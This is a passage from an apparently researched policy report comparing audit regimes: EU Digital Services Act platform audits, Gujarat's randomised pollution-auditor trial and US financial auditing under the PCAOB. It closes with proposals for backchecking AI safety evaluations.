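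Audit verdicts can change sharply from one year to the next. Wikipedia passed on all 77 duties in 2024, then had the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in 2025, with the same auditor. KPMG's method exaggerates the swing somewhat, because KPMG applied each of Wikipedia's article-level verdicts to every duty under that article. Even so, it is hard to believe that Wikipedia's conduct changed that much in a year, and a change in the auditor's approach seems at least as likely.

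The third round of reports was still coming out in December 2026, and nobody has yet published a full count. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year running. An auditor can evidently disagree with its client on substance, and this is probably easier when the regulator has written down what it expects.

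### Why auditors declined to judge

In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including risk assessment, mitigation and the protection of minors. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. Both firms said this was because the Commission was already investigating the company on those points. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces the practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

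Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, answers that nothing in Article 37 explicitly lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is looking at it. EY also wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY could not blame a lack of access. The Commission's audit rules let an auditor leave out a conclusion if it explains why, but they don't specify which explanations are acceptable. The evidence argument seems weak to me as a general policy, because almost any auditor might be missing something that a regulator knows, and the rules require high confidence, not certainty. At the end of 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the practice.

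FTI took the opposite course with X, giving its conclusions even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risks. FTI found that X had broken Article 34(2), on the factors a risk assessment must cover, and Article 35(1), on mitigation. X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. It told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online while limiting their reach. It presented this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI expected it to consider whether the policy also created risks.

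X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these articles, citing the open investigation, uncertainty about the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the industry guidance and gave no conclusion on matters under investigation. According to KPMG, X's second audit contains no negative conclusion on any duty, although BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. That is odd under the Commission's rules, which tie a negative opinion to at least one negative conclusion. Some of the improvement between the two rounds therefore came from a change of auditor.

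X appears to have dropped its auditor for being critical, and the ten-year limit doesn't prevent this because it only restricts how long a company can keep the same auditor. But 17 of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits kept their auditor, even though most of the 17 had received a negative overall opinion. Besides X, only AliExpress switched. It left KPMG for FTI, which had been the firm most critical of its client, and a company seeking a lenient auditor is unlikely to have chosen FTI.

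### The audits beside the Commission's decisions

The Commission's enforcement gives outsiders a rare chance to compare an auditor's opinion with a later official judgement on the same subject, though there are few usable cases so far.

| Company and duty | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X: researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)) | FTI, 2024: compliant | Preliminary charges, then a fine in December 2025 |
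| X: risk factors and mitigation (Articles 34(2) and 35(1)) | FTI, 2024: not compliant. BDO, 2025: no conclusion | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| TikTok: risk assessment (Article 34(1)) | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion | Accepted a binding commitment to withdraw a rewards programme |
| AliExpress: risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion | Fine in July 2026 over unsafe and counterfeit goods |

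The clearest contradiction between an audit and the Commission's findings concerns researchers' access to data, where FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, appears to have passed X wrongly. After reviewing X's internal processes, FTI concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. The Commission had already accused X of failing to do so, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including this one and the duty to keep a usable public archive of advertisements.

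FTI's audit and the Commission's decision are only partly comparable. FTI's audit covered roughly the year to August 2024, since the next audit, published by X (2025), starts on 24 August and the periods have to be continuous. The Commission had been investigating since 2023 and reached its decision more than a year after FTI reported. The two also looked at different things. A company can have a sensible written procedure for handling researchers' requests and still turn researchers away, which an auditor who mainly reads the procedure may miss.

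FTI's two negative findings could still prove wrong. X argued that the Commission might interpret the law differently, which is possible, but the failure to produce a document doesn't depend on a fine point of interpretation.

KPMG declined to judge TikTok on the article of the Act that requires platforms to assess risks before a launch, so there is no audit opinion to compare with the Commission's action. TikTok withdrew its TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU after the Commission intervened, and Albert treats the episode as a warning to platforms that skip this assessment. The episode shows that TikTok's compliance with this duty was worth examining, but not that KPMG should have issued a negative conclusion, because TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme settled the case without a finding that the company broke the law.

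The same gap appears at AliExpress, where KPMG gave no conclusion on 19 duties. The Commission fined the company for failing to curb the sale of unsafe and counterfeit goods (ABC News, *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods*, 2026). The fine came two years after the audited period and may not concern exactly those duties. There is even less to compare for Meta's services. EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion in 2025 because so many investigations were open, and the Commission took further action against Meta in 2026.

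Temu, a Chinese-founded marketplace, had not published any audit by December 2025, some 18 months after the Commission designated it. The Commission has since fined Temu €200 million and, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026), accepted its plan to fix the problems. The fines on X, AliExpress and Temu total €870 million. Before the two largest fines, on AliExpress and Temu, the public had no auditor's verdict on either company's 2024 risk assessment.

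### Whose definition of compliance?

Many of the Act's duties use words such as "timely", "frequently" and "proportionate". Holznagel expected the auditors to decide what these words mean in practice. He found that EY's audit of Facebook copied the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Meta's definitions where Meta had supplied them. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. It counted a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and the penalty was a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no instance of EY calling one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

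He gives an example of what such an approach can miss. Article 38 requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but campaigners pointed out that users had to keep choosing it. EY's report did not mention the problem. Whether the setting breaks the law depends on whether Article 38 requires a lasting choice, and EY had not asked that question.

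The Commission's rules are part of the reason a platform can pass its audit by meeting a weak benchmark. The platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor must base the audit criteria on that information. If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about the benchmark, the recitals call for a "positive with comments" opinion. Holznagel reads the rules more strictly. He thinks the auditor may use a platform's measurements but must interpret the law independently, because Article 37 calls for an assessment of compliance with the Act. He accepts that auditors would then disagree more often, but thinks the disagreement would be useful.

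Auditors already disagree, though this can be hard to see from their verdicts. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audits of eight platforms on the duty to let users declare that a post is commercial. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others.

The accounting firms can fairly reply that the Act demands a high level of assurance about matters that have no settled measure, and that accountants have few precedents for giving it. Zornetta, citing the European Contact Group's 2023 comments on the draft rules, writes that the lack of benchmarks left auditors to resolve the ambiguities alone. Some commentators had asked the Commission to settle for "limited assurance", under which an auditor reports only that it found no evidence of a material error. That would have described some of the work more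 honestly but given the public less information.

### Accountants and algorithms

Most of the firms worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than the audit of past financial statements. An auditor following it inspects records, watches procedures, questions staff, seeks confirmation from third parties and repeats some procedures independently. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok used these techniques to assess recommender systems, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive data. They found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They mainly object that the techniques suit systems that stay the same between checks. An approval procedure that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommender system responds to each user and changes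 constantly.

A platform's account of its own algorithm may also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor could find that the published explanation matches internal documents and still not learn what the system does.

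EY did something like this for YouTube. It inspected documentation and code and found that the main factors in the recommender system matched those YouTube had published. But in its section on limitations, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" about how YouTube's algorithms were designed, run or monitored. It said that it had examined them only as far as needed to gather evidence of compliance, and that algorithms may not always work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Holznagel calls these disclaimers a white flag, and argues that an algorithm's tendency to misbehave is a reason to test it. He also thinks any auditor would probably have "reasonable doubts" about recommender systems after years of research, journalism and leaks.

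None of the auditors' 2025 conclusions on the duties specific to recommender systems were negative, compared with between 13% and 25% a year earlier. Platforms may well have improved their explanations, but the auditors said they were vouching for so little that the result is poor evidence about how the algorithms behave.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users, have them browse, and record what the platform shows them. For example, an auditor could check compliance with the ban on profiling-based advertising to children by recording the advertisements shown to accounts set up as minors. This method tests the platform's behaviour directly and does not require its cooperation, but small choices about the accounts or the length of a session can change the result. The Commission's rules already permit such tests.

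### What the Commission does with the reports

The Commission's audit rules describe the audits as one source of information among several, and the Commission has never presented them as sufficient by themselves. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the Commission and national regulators spent the year after the first round searching the risk assessments and audits for the most prominent and recurrent risks. The reports have also helped outsiders, since nobody outside Meta would otherwise know about the 72 hours or the seven violations.

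Holznagel argues that the Commission could demand more under its existing powers. It could treat an inadequate audit as a breach of Article 37 by the platform, question whether an audit firm is qualified, or revise the audit rules. On 4 December 2026 it opened a six-week call for evidence on how the Act has performed, which gives it an occasion to consider these options. Scott (2026) notes in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that the call covers both how companies comply and what part outside groups should play in enforcement.

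A newly designated service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start date. For OpenAI's ChatGPT, that points to a first audit report by about December 2027. The rules already mention applications built on large language models. Under the rules, the auditor must first assess the company's own controls, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are.

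## Gujarat's pollution audits: changing who picks and pays the auditor

The researchers who studied New York's hiring audits and the EU's platform audits found plenty of weak work, but they could rarely show that a verdict was false because nobody had repeated the measurements. Four economists arranged repeat measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat, where outside auditors check factories for air and water pollution. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they changed the auditors' incentives at about half of 473 factories and left them unchanged at the rest. They chose the factories at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Technicians from other institutions then took new readings, which showed how truthfully the auditors in each group had reported.

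### A system nobody trusted

In 1995, farmers sued the Gujarat state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a history by one of the field trial's funders. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to commission outside audits. Each factory chose and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took readings, and sent a yearly report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

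Gujarat's audit rules looked strict. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes audit teams of four people with scientific degrees, who had to renew their certificates with the regulator every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for no more than three years in a row, compared with ten under the EU's platform law. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. It could also close a factory that filed no audit and cut off its water and electricity.

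Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and factories in the trial's unreformed group reported paying about 24,000 on average. An honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial by far, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the regulator was not following them up.

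### The trial

The trial covered the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. It put 233 factories under new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
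| Backchecks | None announced | 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In 2010, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

In a backcheck, staff from an engineering college visited the factory unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. The colleges could not audit factories of this kind, so they did not compete with the audit firms they checked. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not where one would happen.

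In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy. In the second, they ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial did not test whether factories would accept a levy to fund one.

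Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made these surprise visits to some of the factories under the old rules. Auditors there did not know that anyone might check them, and the results affected nobody's pay. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at factories in both groups.

### What the second measurements found

The results were most striking for airborne dust and soot, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 93% of factories met the limit, but the backchecks found that only 41% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. If factories had really been controlling their emissions just enough to comply, the backchecks would have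 shown the same cluster. The auditors also reported some very clean factories as only just compliant, probably because making up a passing reading cost less than taking a real one.

Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules were false passes. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The rates below are calculated from the estimates that Duflo and colleagues report.

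| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, these figures imply that about 66% of passes were correct under the old rules and about 92% under the new ones. A regulator who already knew that 56% of readings complied therefore learned little from a pass under the old rules.

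Some false reporting continued under the new rules. 39% of the auditors' dust and soot readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backcheck readings.

### The same firms under both sets of rules

Even if the new rules attracted better auditors, that cannot explain these results. The economists compared readings from firms that worked in both groups at once, nine in 2009 and 15 in 2010. These firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules than under the old ones, compared with a gap of 15 points across all firms.

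The comparison also counts against the idea that auditors improved simply because they had more money or knew that researchers were watching, since either would have affected a firm's work for all its clients. The evidence is weaker when the economists compare each firm's readings directly with backchecks, for which they had far fewer measurements. That estimate is in the same direction, but it could plausibly be due to chance.

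The trial is unusually strong evidence against having companies pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. In every market the economists knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. After Enron and other accounting scandals, US lawmakers created a body to oversee auditors but still let companies hire them.

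The economists found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat, but 29% of readings there were still false passes. Defenders of the model can reply that a few large, well-known firms have more reputation to lose than Gujarat's small ones. The economists doubt that reputation is enough even in markets with a few large firms, given the recent history of the United States.

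### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. The economists had too few factories to test the changes separately, and they expected some to do little alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings, or share the money with the factory. Backchecks would deter auditors less if factories still chose them, because auditors known for leniency would still get work. Even an auditor assigned at random by the regulator could not take proper readings if the fee didn't cover their cost.

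There is limited evidence on the separate effects of two parts of the package, accuracy pay and backchecks. When accuracy pay began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), with no such jump under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus mattered, provided nothing else changed under the new rules at the start of that year. Late in the trial, audit firms that had recently had a backcheck also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so a government that copied only one part of the package could not count on any of the 80% cut.

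### The arithmetic of backchecks

Checking one reading in five sounds lax, but the risk to an auditor builds up with each false reading. If every reading has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, and a backcheck always exposes a false one, the chance that an auditor who files *n* false readings gets caught at least once is

P(caught) = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

For five false readings, that is 1 − 0.33, or 67%, and for ten it is 89%. The table also includes two weaker schemes, one in which a backcheck detects only half of the false readings it covers and one that checks only 5% of readings.

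| False readings | 20% checked, all recognised | 20% checked, half recognised | 5% checked, all recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 64% |

The 67% chance of exposure applies only if the checks are independent, as when five false readings are spread over five visits. A college team measures several pollutants each time it visits a factory, so five false readings from one visit are either all caught or all missed, and the chance of exposure is still about 20%. For the same reason, backchecks are a greater threat to an auditor with many clients than to one with a single client.

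The penalty must also be large enough to deter fraud. With a 20% chance of being caught, fraud is profitable on average unless the penalty is more than five times the gain. If an auditor saves 10,000 rupees by inventing a set of readings, the penalty has to exceed 50,000 rupees, which is more than the fee for the whole audit. Withholding the fee would therefore not be enough, but the loss of future work could be, since a team may audit 15 factories a year.

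### Cleaner factories

Better reports led some factories to pollute less. In the survey after the trial, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, while the fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

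The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the economists capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think those readings are genuine because the same factories had records of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because an honest audit was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

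Between a quarter and a third of factories filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules had no clear effect on that share. Some of these factories had closed or said the requirement did not apply to them, much as many New York employers say of the hiring law. The economists tentatively estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the gains might fade after two years if, for example, the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

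### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court did not agree until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors would also "have their work double-checked for accuracy". However, 3ie found that as of 2019 officials were still reading the reports themselves and nobody was returning to the factories to measure pollution. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspects that the obstacle was a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

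Without backchecks, no one can tell whether the 80% cut in false passes has lasted. India's state auditor, the CAG, raised further problems in *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (2022). The scheme's audit reports did not assess how much particular industries were likely to pollute, although this was one of its original aims, and the public could not see the environmental information.

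Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the model but did not adopt it. India's government has since issued national rules under which an agency certifies environmental auditors and monitors their work, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains. The rules also assign auditors at random, according to Inclusive IAS's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules still need pooled fees and repeat audits, because auditors who depend on satisfied clients become lenient.

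### More inspections, little effect

A regulator could instead send its own inspectors more often. The same economists tested this in Gujarat during the audit trial, and excluded the factories involved from their estimate of how the audit reforms affected pollution. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report that compliance rose only slightly when they doubled the rate of inspection at some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random.

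The economists attributed the weak result to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of all factories got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The extra random visits found fewer of the extreme violators for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. In simulations based on the trial, visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on a model of the regulator's behaviour, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits did little.

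The two trials' findings on randomness are consistent. Random backchecks work because every auditor has to fear one, whereas a random inspection of a mildly polluting factory uses up a visit and seldom leads to a serious penalty. The regulator could also have chosen better which factories to inspect, since the economists found that it had poor information on pollution. Honest audit reports would help it decide where to send its inspectors. New York's regulator waited for complaints, which rarely came, and had neither good reports nor a good way to choose whom to inspect.

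### Could the same reforms work for AI?

Everyone in Gujarat agreed on what to measure. The law set a limit in milligrams, and two teams with the same equipment could expect similar readings from the same chimney. Many AI risks have no agreed unit, no limit and no test that two teams would run in the same way. The chemistry experts who rated Anthropic's model disagreed among themselves, and if a second panel had reached a different view, there would have been no agreed way to tell which panel was wrong.

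Other AI audits come closer to a pollution reading. A backchecker with the applicant records could recalculate the impact ratios in a New York hiring audit within hours. For a platform, it could use the simulated accounts that Solarova and colleagues propose. A backcheck of a language model's safety tests would take more preparation:

1. The developer keeps a copy of the exact version that the auditor tested, with its filters, settings and instructions.
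2. Another organisation picks a random sample of the auditor's tests, and neither the auditor nor the developer knows in advance which ones.
3. It reruns them with the same tools, number of attempts and scoring rules, and adds new questions of the same kind in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones.
4. It compares the results, using a margin of error that all sides accepted beforehand.
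5. It repeats some tests on the public product through ordinary accounts, to check that customers are getting the system the auditor saw.

The last step deals with a problem Gujarat also had. Factories there knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day.

The margin matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an auditor reports harmful answers to 5% of 400 requests, and a backchecker finds 8% with 400 similar ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve, which is too often to justify accusing the auditor. With 2,000 requests each, chance would almost never produce such a gap. A backchecker that is better at prompting the model may also get a higher score on a test of dangerous abilities, even if the auditor was honest. Gujarat's technicians avoided most of this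 difficulty by following standard procedures.

Random assignment and pooled fees do not require a unit of measurement, so regulators could copy them more widely. A regulator could collect a levy from developers or platforms, set fees high enough to pay for proper testing, and draw each company's auditor from a list of qualified firms. Under this system, X could not have replaced FTI after a critical report. The obstacle is the small number of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas three accounting firms did nearly all of the EU's first platform audits. Auditors also need time to learn a complicated company, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year. The company still would not choose its auditor, and a new auditor would not have to start from nothing every year.

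Auditors' access to company information would need separate rules. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and found that all of them had some way for auditors to see confidential information. Outsiders examining AI products had struggled to get such access. A randomly assigned auditor might struggle more than one the company chose itself.

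Paying auditors for accuracy is the riskiest part to copy. If this worked in Gujarat, it was because a backcheck came close to the truth. Where experts disagree about what a test result means, a bonus for matching the backchecker would reward auditors for guessing the backchecker's opinion. An auditor who noticed a danger that everyone else had missed would lose money by reporting it.

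## Financial auditing: attesting companies' own reports and inspecting the auditors

The Gujarat reforms took the choice of auditor away from the factory. In US financial auditing, the company still hires and pays its auditor, but a public body inspects the auditor's work. Many proposals for auditing AI developers borrow this design, partly because financial auditors have long handled confidential records for clients who want to pass.

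### Who does what

A company's management prepares the accounts under published accounting rules, which in the US come from a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board. An accounting firm then audits the accounts against those rules. It examines records, checks inventory, asks banks to confirm balances and signs an opinion on whether the accounts are free of errors large enough to matter to investors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the auditing standards, inspects accounting firms and can discipline them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its rules and budget.

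PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's file and judge whether the evidence in it was enough to support the opinion. Unlike the backcheckers in Gujarat, they do not repeat the audit. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, and by the same logic, a file that passes inspection does not prove that they were right.

### Enron and the law that followed

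Congress created this system after the energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had overstated its profits for years and kept debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen could have lost more than its audit fee by disputing Enron's accounts.

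The fees do not prove that Andersen's partners sold their opinion, and some people at the firm objected. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen's head office, disputed several of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in 2001 after Enron complained. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said in a June 2026 speech (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*) that even when people at Andersen knew the right accounting answer, the firm had no reliable way to make it prevail.

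The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and required the lead audit partner to hand over to another partner after five years. It also ended the profession's self-regulation by setting up the PCAOB, a non-profit corporation funded mainly by fees from public companies and stockbrokers.

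### Self-assessment with and without an outside check

Section 404 of the Act comes close to providing a natural comparison of self-audits with and without an outside check. It concerns a company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. Under section 404(a), management assesses these controls every year and reports whether they work. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor must also test the controls and give its own opinion. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an auditor's opinion on a developer's safety procedures, not its test scores.

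Smaller companies do not have to get the auditor's opinion. Gates and Leuschner (2007), in *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, found qualified support for the view that the Act had hurt small firms, at least at first. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million. In 2020, the SEC extended the exemption to most companies with annual revenue under $100 million.

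Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what the exemption saves and costs. They traced the costs to exempt companies that failed to disclose ineffective controls. Because the researchers could not count undisclosed weaknesses directly, their cost estimates depend on how well they inferred them.

The savings estimate comes from comparing audit fee growth at exempt and non-exempt companies between 2003 and 2014, according to the law blog freewritings.law (2018).

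| Estimated effect of the exemption, 2007–2014 | Total |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Profits lost because companies left hidden weaknesses unrepaired | $719 million |
| Fall in share values that came late because companies hid weaknesses | $935 million |

Adding the two costs together would exaggerate the case against the exemption. When bad news reaches the market late, investors who bought in the meantime overpaid, but those who sold to them gained. The lost profits are a more straightforward cost, and they alone come to nearly twice the fees saved. However, the fee figure understates the savings from the exemption because it leaves out what companies save on their own staff and software. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, says these internal costs are hard to separate from other spending, and that compliance costs smaller companies more in proportion to their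 size.

More recent evidence points the other way. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (Whited, 2024) compared companies that gained the 2020 exemption with others, before and after the change. The exempted companies did not report serious weaknesses in their controls more often, correct errors in their accounts more often, or show more signs of manipulated earnings. The first result is weak evidence, because a company that no longer pays an auditor to look for weaknesses may find fewer. The other two are stronger evidence, but the exempted companies had been through attestation before 2020 and may have kept the controls they built for it.

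Whited also found that exempted companies rarely pay for the attestation voluntarily, and inferred that they do not think it is worth the money. It may not be worth the money to the companies themselves, but much of the benefit goes to investors. A company with something to hide also has an extra reason not to buy the attestation.

Neither study compares an outside check with no outside check, because exempt companies must still have their accounts audited. An AI developer's safety report often undergoes no such audit, so an attestation might achieve more for it, if the auditor knew what to test.

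As a cheaper measure, GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose whether they had obtained the attestation. Investors could then at least tell attested reports from unattested ones.

The SEC now wants to exempt many more companies. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) proposes to require the attestation only from companies that have had a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have reported publicly for at least five. About 81% of public companies would be exempt. About 65% now fall below the SEC's top size category, and some of those still need an attestation. The SEC points out that the remaining 19% account for 93.5% of the total public float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a letter to the SEC that some 1,600 companies would lose a check they now have, and that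 not all of them are small. GE Vernova, a power equipment maker with a float of $144 billion, would be exempt because it separated from General Electric too recently.

### Does inspecting auditors improve audits?

The PCAOB's first inspections reached auditors and their clients at different times. Using these differences, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that share prices moved more in response to a company's earnings news after its auditor came under inspection. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, but it does not establish that the figures had become more accurate.

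Some foreign governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, even though auditors in those countries had clients listed in the US. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, reported more serious control weaknesses and had clients with fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed systematically before inspections began. Governments that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways from those that do not, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, both studies point in the same direction, and neither relies on the PCAOB's own grades.

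Those grades have improved substantially. The most widely used grade is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. The figures below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value.

| Share of inspected audits with too little evidence | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
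|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most files for their risk, so these are not failure rates for audits in general. The rates also depend heavily on who inspects and what they look at. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a survey of audit regulators around the world, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% in 2025.

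EY credits its 5% rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains the whole change. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the odds that the fall from 20% to 8% was due to sampling chance at 1 in 14,000, but a change in which audits the inspectors chose could still explain it.

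Kramer also noticed that the PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 dated Deloitte's and KPMG's 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. An audit firm may challenge a draft report before the PCAOB's members, and may then ask the SEC to review the final version. Kramer suspects that one or more firms succeeded in having findings removed, most likely by the members themselves. He admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps the drafts and any challenges secret. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved a good deal. Better auditing, or more lenient inspection of everyone, would explain that more easily than a favour to the Big Four.

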